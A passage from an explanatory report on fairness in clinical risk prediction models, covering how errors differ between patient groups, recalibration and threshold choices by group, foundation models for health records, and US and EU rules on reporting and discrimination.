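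Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah caution that imposing equality as a strict constraint might reduce performance less than adding a penalty. Zhao and colleagues still recommend equal opportunity constraints in training if developers document the losses and justify them clinically. But a clinic that wants equal sensitivity can instead set a different threshold for each group. This also adds false alarms, though it leaves the risk estimates unchanged.

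### Why rebalancing studies report larger gains

Afrose and colleagues reported large gains in sensitivity from double prioritized correction on the same MIMIC-III benchmark where Pfohl and colleagues found that no method beat the pooled model. Both results can be correct, because sensitivity depends on the classification threshold, while Pfohl and colleagues used only measures that don't. Similarly, rebalancing narrowed the gaps in sensitivity in Reeves and colleagues' suicide prediction models but barely changed the AUROC within groups.

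The methods also differ in which records they repeat. Double prioritized correction copies only a group's events, which raises the predicted risks of similar patients. Balanced batches repeat a group's events and non-events by the same factor. Black patients at Stanford would appear about five times as often in training, but 2% of their records would still be deaths, so the repetition should not raise their predicted risks.

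The choice of baseline also matters. Afrose and colleagues did not compare their method with lowering the threshold to raise sensitivity in small groups. Pfohl and colleagues compared each alternative with a pooled model whose network size, learning rate and dropout they had tuned.

The wider literature may be too optimistic for similar reasons. In the review by Gadhoumi and colleagues, every method that altered the training data or process was reported as effective. But the studies had no common definition of success, and no research team asked patients or clinicians how large a reduction in bias would matter. The reviewers suspect that researchers are less likely to publish negative results.

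### Bias, variance and noise

If changing the training method seldom helps, the next step is to find out where a group's errors come from. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, divide the expected error in each group into three parts:

error = noise + bias + variance

- Noise is the error that even the best possible model would make with the available predictors.
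- Bias here means the extra error that arises when a type of model can't fit the group's pattern of risk, however many patients it learns from.
- Variance is the extra error that comes from the chance selection of patients in the training data.

For yes-or-no predictions, the error formula weights the noise and variance terms, because a chance change in the model can correct a mistake as well as cause one. The gap in error between two groups is the sum of their differences in noise, bias and variance. Better predictor variables reduce noise, a more flexible model reduces bias, and training on more patients reduces variance.

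Chen and colleagues prove that if two groups differ in noise, no model can equalise their expected errors without new information or added bias or variance. When a gap comes from noise, a penalty can therefore close it only by making predictions worse than they need to be, which helps explain why the penalties reduced performance so much.

Training a separate model for each group can reduce bias, but it often gives disappointing results because each model learns from fewer patients, which increases variance. In preliminary tests by Chen and colleagues, separate models had higher error rates in both groups than a single model.

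### More patients or better predictors?

Noise and bias are hard to measure directly, but a learning curve shows whether more patients would help. Developers train the model on random subsets of increasing size, measure each group's error on patients outside the training data, and fit the curve

error = αn^(−β) + δ

where n is the number of training patients from the group. The first term shrinks as n grows. The second, δ, is the error that would remain with unlimited data, which comes from noise and any lasting bias. In the invented example below, two groups have the same error with 400 patients each, and β is 0.5 in both.

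| Training patients from the group | Error in group E | Error in group F |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 20% | 20% |
| 1,600 | 15% | 19% |
| 6,400 | 12.5% | 18.5% |
| Unlimited | 10% | 18% |

Collecting data from more patients would greatly reduce the error in group E but would help little in group F, so for group F developers should look for better predictors or try another type of model.

Chen and colleagues fitted such curves to census data on who earns more than $50,000. When they increased the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 people, the gap between the shares of male and female high earners that the model missed fell by 40%. They estimated that unlimited data would still leave a gap of about 4 percentage points, and that the gap in false positives would stay at about 8 points, roughly where it was with the full data set.

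They also predicted hospital death from the clinical notes of 25,879 intensive care patients in MIMIC-III. Error differed significantly between ethnic groups. It was lowest for Hispanic patients, one of the smallest groups, and much higher for Black patients, although their death rates were similar (10.3% and 10.9%). Some of the gaps narrowed as the training set grew. Among cancer patients, error rates ranged from 12% to 30% across ethnic groups, which suggests that better predictors might help for these patients. Chance probably accounts for part of that range, because the data included only about 570 Asian patients in total and the researchers singled out cancer for its large gaps.

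A learning curve could help explain why the AUROC at Stanford was equally low for the youngest and oldest patients. The training data included about 900 deaths in the oldest group, so noise is the more likely cause of its low AUROC. There were only about 100 deaths in the youngest group, where the cause could be either noise or variance.

Pfohl and colleagues conclude that improving predictions for a group may require more patients or more informative predictors, both of which can be difficult to obtain. If β is 0.5, halving the excess error takes four times as many patients. For Black patients at Stanford, that would mean about 33,000 instead of 8,189, which would probably require data from other hospitals. The new records would also need accurate outcome labels, because this method of splitting the error does not address label error.

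*Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements* describes models that predict death within 30 days from the first six hours of intensive care in MIMIC-IV. Adding the radiology reports and ECG measurements did not measurably improve predictions. The AUROC was still lower for patients aged 80 or over (0.85) than for those aged 18 to 49 (0.95).

### Foundation models for health records

A foundation model first learns general patterns from a large collection of records, rather than learning to predict one chosen outcome. For example, Steinberg and colleagues trained MOTOR to predict when each of about 8,000 medical codes will next appear in a patient's record. The foundation model produces a summary of each patient's record, and developers can then train a simple model on these summaries to predict one outcome. Steinberg and colleagues report that this can reduce the number of labelled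 patients needed by up to 95%. In principle, this approach should reduce variance most in groups with few events, because the summaries draw on patterns learned from everyone's records.

*A clinically meaningful foundation model evaluation for structured electronic health records* (Jeanselme, Jing and colleagues, 2025) compared six foundation models with conventional ones (logistic regression and boosted trees). The researchers pretrained the foundation models on records from Columbia University's medical centre, which has about 6.7 million patients, and separately on MIMIC-IV. The Columbia tests covered 14 outcomes. For each outcome, the researchers measured the largest difference in AUROC between one group and everyone else, with groups defined by sex, race and how often patients used healthcare. The table gives averages for Columbia, with up to 100,000 labelled records for each task.

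| Model | Average AUROC | Average gap between groups |
|---|---|---|
| MOTOR | 0.79 | 0.06 |
| CEHR-GPT | 0.76 | 0.07 |
| Mamba | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| Llama | 0.75 | 0.07 |
| CEHR-BERT | 0.73 | 0.09 |
| CORE-BEHRT | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Best conventional model for each task | 0.76 | 0.14 |

MOTOR's result is the most encouraging, because its gap was less than half that of the conventional models and its AUROC was higher. CORE-BEHRT also had a smaller gap, but it ranked patients much less accurately overall, so its gap may be smaller only because it did worse for the groups that conventional models serve best. Checking this would require each group's AUROC, which the averages don't show.

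The gap narrowed most clearly between patients who use healthcare often and those who seldom do. The evidence on race is weaker, because race was missing for 62% of Columbia's patients. Jeanselme and colleagues warn that a smaller gap for one type of group doesn't guarantee a smaller gap for another.

With few labelled patients, foundation models were also less well calibrated than the best conventional models, with an average calibration error of 0.07 to 0.08 compared with 0.04. A Mamba model pretrained at Stanford consistently did worse on Columbia's patients than one pretrained at Columbia, so a small hospital might not be able to rely on another hospital's model.

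The advantage also faded for outcomes with event rates below 1%. For chronic lymphocytic leukaemia, a blood cancer, the best conventional model had an AUROC of 0.72, while the foundation models ranged from 0.47 to 0.65. For stroke, no foundation model beat the best conventional model, though MOTOR came close (0.876 against 0.882). Jeanselme and colleagues suggest that pretraining may discard information about rare conditions. Models predicting suicide death had the widest gaps between patient groups, and suicide death is far rarer than stroke or this leukaemia, so pretraining may help those models least.

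## Does evaluating a model by patient group lead to more equal performance?

Evaluating a model by patient group doesn't make its performance more equal unless someone acts on the result. A hospital can withhold the model, limit it to some groups, predict a different outcome, recalibrate the risks by group or set a separate threshold for each group. Recalibration has the clearest rationale when a model overestimates or underestimates a group's risk. Most of the evidence for these actions comes from old records rather than from patients whose care changed. Of the studies that Gadhoumi and colleagues reviewed, seven recalibrated a model's output and three changed the predicted outcome, but none of the models were in clinical use.

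### Six responses to one result

In the example of three risk tiers, evaluating the group-blind model by group at a threshold of 10% shows that it overstates risk in group B and has a negative net benefit there. The choice of response to this finding matters a great deal. The table shows the results of six responses for each group, per 1,000 patients. Every row counts nine false alarms as equal to one true positive.

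| Response | Net benefit, A | Net benefit, B | Sensitivity, A | Sensitivity, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use the model unchanged | 60.0 | −5.8 | 80% | 80% |
| Withhold it from everyone | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Use it only in group A | 60.0 | 0 | 80% | 0% |
| Recalibrate by group, keep the 10% threshold | 60.0 | 4.6 | 80% | 50% |
| Recalibrate, lower B's threshold to 3% | 60.0 | −5.8 | 80% | 80% |
| Recalibrate, raise A's threshold to 20% | 45.0 | 4.6 | 50% | 50% |

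Recalibration gives both groups their highest net benefit, but it also creates a 30-point gap in sensitivity that the unchanged model didn't have. Closing that gap would mean either more false alarms in group B or more missed events in group A. A hospital that hasn't decided which kind of equality it wants could see the same evaluation as a reason for any of these actions except perhaps the second.

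### Withholding the model or limiting its use

Withholding the model spares group B some needless interventions, but group A loses far more than group B gains. Withholding a model makes more sense when it does harm overall or when a better one is available. For example, Kaiser Permanente did not use the models that predicted suicide death with the widest performance gaps, and its clinics use models that predict suicide attempts instead.

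Alberola and colleagues propose a pipeline that ends in one of four recommendations: go back to data preparation, use the model only as a benchmark, test a corrected version on outside data, or consider a supervised clinical evaluation. It recommends considering a clinical evaluation only for models that have already passed external validation and a review of calibration and threshold. They demonstrated the pipeline on two public data sets, which does not show that its recommendations help patients.

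Roller and colleagues argue that a model should not be barred for performing unequally across patient groups. They say a biased model with clear warnings may still be useful, especially where clinicians have no other decision support. They want each model to come with something like the leaflet in a box of medicine, listing its performance by group and the groups that were scarce in its training data, so that clinicians know when to override it. They add that disclosing these limitations must not become an excuse for leaving the model as it is.

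They argue for this but didn't test whether clinicians make better decisions with a leaflet. Much would depend on what it contained. Their own model of hospital death had an AUPRC of only 0.36 for Black women, but a doctor can't tell from that number whether a predicted risk of 20% is too high or too low for their patient. The ratio of observed to predicted events would be more useful.

Excluding a group from a model's use also leaves its members with the care they had before, and the poor result behind the decision may be due to chance. Coley and colleagues' suicide prediction model performed poorly for American Indian and Alaska Native patients, but that finding was based on perhaps two or three deaths. A similar model later performed well at an Indian Health Service unit. The two settings differ, but a health system that had excluded the group everywhere after the first result might have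 withheld a useful model.

### Predicting a different outcome

Changing the outcome the model predicts is the right response when the recorded label is a poor measure of what the clinic cares about, as healthcare costs were of medical need. Zhao and colleagues explain that disadvantaged patients spend less on care even when their health risks are as great as other patients', so a model that predicts costs underestimates their needs.

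Evaluating a model by group might not catch this. A model that predicts costs could be perfectly calibrated for them in every group. Alberola and colleagues check the outcome before they compare errors between groups, because a column that looks valid may reflect both real events and quirks in how patients were followed up.

However, a better label may exist for fewer patients. A diagnosis confirmed by chart review is more reliable than a billing code, but reviewers can't read millions of charts, so a small group could have too few confirmed events to train or test a model. For outcomes such as death in hospital, the existing label is already reliable, so using a different label would help little.

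### Recalibration by group

Recalibration takes the model's predicted risk p and replaces it with a corrected risk p′. The usual formula works on the log-odds:

ln[p′ / (1 − p′)] = a + b × ln[p / (1 − p)]

Developers estimate a and b for each group by fitting a logistic regression to the outcomes of patients who were not in the training data. The intercept, a, raises or lowers all the group's predicted risks. The slope, b, spreads the predictions out if it is above 1 and pulls extreme ones towards the middle if it is below 1. The predictions stay the same if a = 0 and b = 1.

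In the example, the group-blind model predicts risks of 39.0%, 11.3% and 1.6% for its three tiers. For group B, the intercept a is −1.14 and the slope b is 1, which multiplies the odds by 0.32 and lowers the risks to 16.9%, 3.9% and 0.5%. These are the true risks, so the group-blind model differs from the group-aware one only in lacking a separate intercept for each group.

The number of events needed for recalibration depends on how wrong the model is. When the outcome is rare and only the intercept needs estimating, the intercept's standard error is about 1 divided by the square root of the number of events. The table uses this approximation. A correction based on few events adds its own error, so the last column shows how far off the model's odds must be before recalibration improves them on average.

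| Events in the group | Corrected odds are probably right to within a factor of | Recalibration helps on average if the original odds are wrong by more than a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.86 | 1.37 |
| 30 | 1.43 | 1.20 |
| 100 | 1.22 | 1.11 |
| 400 | 1.10 | 1.05 |

About 100 events is therefore a reasonable target for estimating the intercept, though fewer may be enough if the error is large. Group B has only 20 events, so the multiplier of 0.32 is uncertain, with a 95% range of about 0.20 to 0.51. Across that range, the high tier stays above the 10% threshold and the medium tier stays below it, so the clinic would flag the same patients.

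Estimating the slope takes more data than estimating the intercept. For a model with an AUROC of about 0.80, the 95% range for the slope is roughly ±0.16 with 100 events and ±0.30 with 30. With 30 events, a true slope of 1 could easily be estimated as 0.75, so for a small group it is usually safer to estimate only the intercept. Stanford's validation set has only about 20 deaths among Black patients, and each half of the outpatient suicide data has the equivalent of about 10 independent events for Black patients. In the suicide data, even the intercept would be uncertain by nearly a factor of two.

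Recalibration has two limits that more events won't remove. It keeps patients within a group in the same order of risk, so it can't help those the model ranks badly. It also matches predictions to recorded outcomes, so if officials misclassify suicides more often among Black people, recalibrating by race would leave their predicted risks too low.

In Britain, evaluation led to different heart-risk scores. According to Zhao and colleagues, older scores in the Framingham study tradition were unevenly calibrated across white European, South Asian and Black British people. The newer scores QRISK3 and QR4 include ethnicity and deprivation as predictors, and their developers checked calibration by group. This example doesn't show whether gaps in heart disease care narrowed afterwards.

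Adjusting for ethnicity can also go wrong, so a correction by group needs checking as much as the model it corrects. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a correction for Black ethnicity that UK laboratories used when estimating kidney function. Critics questioned it because it may affect who gets referred to a specialist or qualifies for a transplant.

### Separate thresholds for each group

The main argument for setting a separate threshold for each patient group is that it can directly equalise sensitivity, which matters most when being flagged gives a patient access to scarce help. Two other arguments for group thresholds don't depend on equal sensitivity.

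If clinicians record only half of a group's events, a patient in that group whose risk is 5% based on recorded events has a true risk of about 10%. The clinic could then treat patients with the same true risk alike by lowering that group's threshold from 10% to 5%. To do this, it would need outside evidence of how many events are missing and whether they are missing evenly across the group.

The other concerns how well the treatment works in each group. If a treatment worked twice as well in one group and caused the same harm, a 10% threshold for everyone else would correspond to about 5.3% in that group. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues allow for this by letting each group have its own threshold and treatment effect.

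The argument against equalising sensitivity is that it treats people at equal risk differently. In the earlier example of two groups of 10,000, the extra patients flagged in group B had a risk of 5%, while 9,000 patients in group A with the same risk did not get a call. That is hard to explain to someone in group A, or to the many people in group B who get an intervention they don't need. A clinic can avoid the extra false alarms by raising group A's threshold instead, but it then equalises sensitivity by missing more events in group A, which critics call levelling down.

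Staff also need to know each patient's group, which the record may not show, and need a rule for patients who belong to more than one. A threshold chosen on only a few events may do badly in new patients, as Afrose and colleagues found for patients under 30.

In the United States, using thresholds that differ by race also carries a legal risk, which grew in 2026. In July, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) changed its regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which bans discrimination by race, colour or national origin in federally funded programmes. The regulations used to cover practices that merely had unequal effects, but now prohibit only intentional discrimination. The head of the HHS civil rights office said the department would not press hospitals to "sort people by race to satisfy a statistic".

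LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026), a summary by an association of care providers for older people, reports that HHS also removed a provision that let organisations give special consideration to race in order to reach groups their programmes served poorly. A hospital that flagged Black patients at a lower risk threshold than white patients might have used that provision to justify doing so, but no longer can. Neither summary discusses prediction models, so it is uncertain how the rule would apply to thresholds. Using race to recalibrate patients' predicted risks could face a similar challenge, but the hospital could at least show that the corrected risks were more accurate.

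### Choosing between models by subgroup net benefit

Clinics can use subgroup net benefit, which adds the share of people without the event to a weighted net benefit, to choose a model for each patient group. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues point out that the score for a whole population is the weighted average of the scores for its groups. If resources are not limited, choosing the best model for each group therefore also gives the best result for the whole population, and no group has to do worse for another to benefit.

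The main choice in their diabetes example was whether to include ethnicity in the model. Including it narrowed the gap between the Asian and white groups. Compared with having no lifestyle programme, the model with ethnicity also raised the score per 10,000 people by 25 in the Black group and 11 in the other minority group. The researchers also built a separate model for each ethnic group, adding data from similar people in the other groups. These models did about as well as the single model with ethnicity, so there was little reason to maintain several.

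Calibration by group had already supported the same choice, because the model without ethnicity understated risk in all three minority groups. The score added an estimate of how much the choice mattered, and to whom. That estimate is still a calculation, in which the researchers took the programme's effect from an earlier trial and assumed that everyone the model flagged would take part.

In the lung cancer example, the thresholds mattered much more than the choice of model. The researchers predicted lung cancer within six years for 480,488 people in UK Biobank and compared fifths of the population grouped by deprivation. They set the threshold for a CT scan at a risk of 1.5% and assumed that screening cuts deaths from the cancer by 20%. Three models, with and without deprivation as a predictor, gave almost the same results. Screening raised the score of the most deprived fifth from 9,933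 to 9,938 and that of the least deprived from 9,975 to 9,976, which narrowed the gap from 42 to 38.

At that threshold, the models selected just under 5% of people for a scan. The researchers then considered having only enough scans for 3% or 1% of people. They tried thresholds from 1.5% to 10%, allowing a different threshold for the most deprived fifth than for everyone else. They kept a combination if no other did better both overall and for the most deprived fifth.

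| Share of people who can have a scan | Range in the overall score | Range in the score of the most deprived fifth |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.8 per 10,000 | 4.2 per 10,000 |
| 1% | 0.7 per 10,000 | 2.8 per 10,000 |

When only 3% of people could be scanned, the choice of thresholds decided most of what the most deprived people stood to gain, since even unlimited screening was worth only 5.0 to them. The overall score is an average, so any choice that lowers it while helping the most deprived must take more from the other groups in total than it gives, even if the loss to the population looks tiny. Whether to accept that trade-off is a political question, but the calculation at least measures its size. Buying more scans would avoid it. Title VI does not cover deprivation, so these thresholds would also be easier to defend than thresholds by race.

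### How often researchers evaluate by group

Rountree, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, looked at 45 highly cited articles, 23 on cardiovascular disease and 22 on COVID-19. None reported a fairness metric. The COVID-19 articles did no better than the cardiovascular ones, although the researchers had expected them to because work on COVID-19 models began when fairness metrics were already well known.

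The figure of zero out of 45 sounds worse than it is, because Rountree and colleagues also say that comparing performance between groups, for example AUROC by sex or race, was "somewhat common". They found no discussion of what the differences meant for fairness, and no use of explicit fairness measures such as equal opportunity.

Many of the articles could not have compared performance across racial and ethnic groups. Only 24 of the 45 had any data on race or ethnicity, and in 18 of those, more than half of the patients belonged to one group. Articles in less prominent journals, or on other diseases, may differ.

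Neither review can show whether reporting has improved since November 2023. Rountree and colleagues searched that month, before the main reporting guideline and the US rule described below. The review by Gadhoumi and colleagues came out in June 2026 but covers studies only up to November 2022.

### What guidelines and regulators ask for

TRIPOD+AI, published in the *BMJ* in 2024, is a checklist of what a paper on a clinical prediction model should report. According to Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues, 11 of its 27 items urge developers to consider underserved groups. They also credit it with the advice to focus on groups with known health inequalities, which limits the number of comparisons. But the checklist only covers reporting, so a paper can follow every item and still describe a model that performs much worse for some patient groups than for others.

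The US rule comes from Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination in federally funded health programmes. Section 92.210 of the 2024 regulations, reproduced in AGORA's *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools*, applies the ban to the tools that clinicians use to make decisions about care, and covers race, colour, national origin, sex, age and disability. An organisation must make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure any of these characteristics, and then to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them (CustomsMobile, 2024).

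Those duties depend on a model's inputs, not on its performance. The group-blind model in the example harms group B but doesn't use group membership, so the duties to identify the model and reduce the risk would not apply, although the general ban would. Both duties would apply to the diabetes model if ethnicity were added, even though adding it helped minority groups. Most clinical models use age or sex, so the duties already cover them.

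In a letter about the rule, HHS also explains that it does not prescribe which steps an organisation must take. McDermott's *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools*, a law firm's guide, notes that the rule's definition of these tools covers non-automated tools as well as software, and that HHS does not say how often organisations must assess them.

Section 92.210 has survived the changes since 2025. In October 2025 a federal court struck down parts of the 2024 regulations that extended sex discrimination to gender identity. A June 2026 notice in the Federal Register (2026) lists the affected provisions, which do not include Section 92.210, and confirms that the rest remain in force. LeadingAge describes the July change as limited to Title VI. But the same civil rights office enforces both laws, so its new stance on unequal effects could influence how hard it pursues a hospital whose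 model merely performs worse for one group. HHS says it will still consider statistical disparities as evidence of intentional discrimination.

Another set of US requirements has shrunk. A federal certification programme required developers of health record software to supply "model cards" describing the AI tools in their products. *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, a proposal from ONC, the agency that runs the programme, would have removed all the model card requirements. The law firm Reed Smith reports that the agency cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility. The final rule appeared in October 2026. *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the rule drops 14 of the programme's 60 criteria, rather than the 34 proposed. The rule also revises seven criteria, the same number as proposed, so the model card requirements have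 probably gone.

The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, requires the instructions for a high-risk system to include, when appropriate, its performance for specific groups of people (Article 13, cited by Roller and colleagues).

### Have these requirements narrowed gaps in care?

No published study appears to have shown that TRIPOD+AI, Section 92.210 or model cards narrowed a gap in care between patient groups. The regulator's complaint about model cards has some merit, but the lack of such evidence doesn't show that the cards are ineffective.

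Answering this question would require measuring the care patients receive as well as the model's performance. Gadhoumi and colleagues describe a review process at Duke Health that first runs a new model on current patients without alerting staff, then tries it with a small number of users and compares it with existing practice. At that second stage, a hospital could randomly assign some wards to a model recalibrated by patient group and others to the original, and compare who received extra care. For an outcome as rare as suicide, many hospitals would have to take part to learn anything about the smallest groups.
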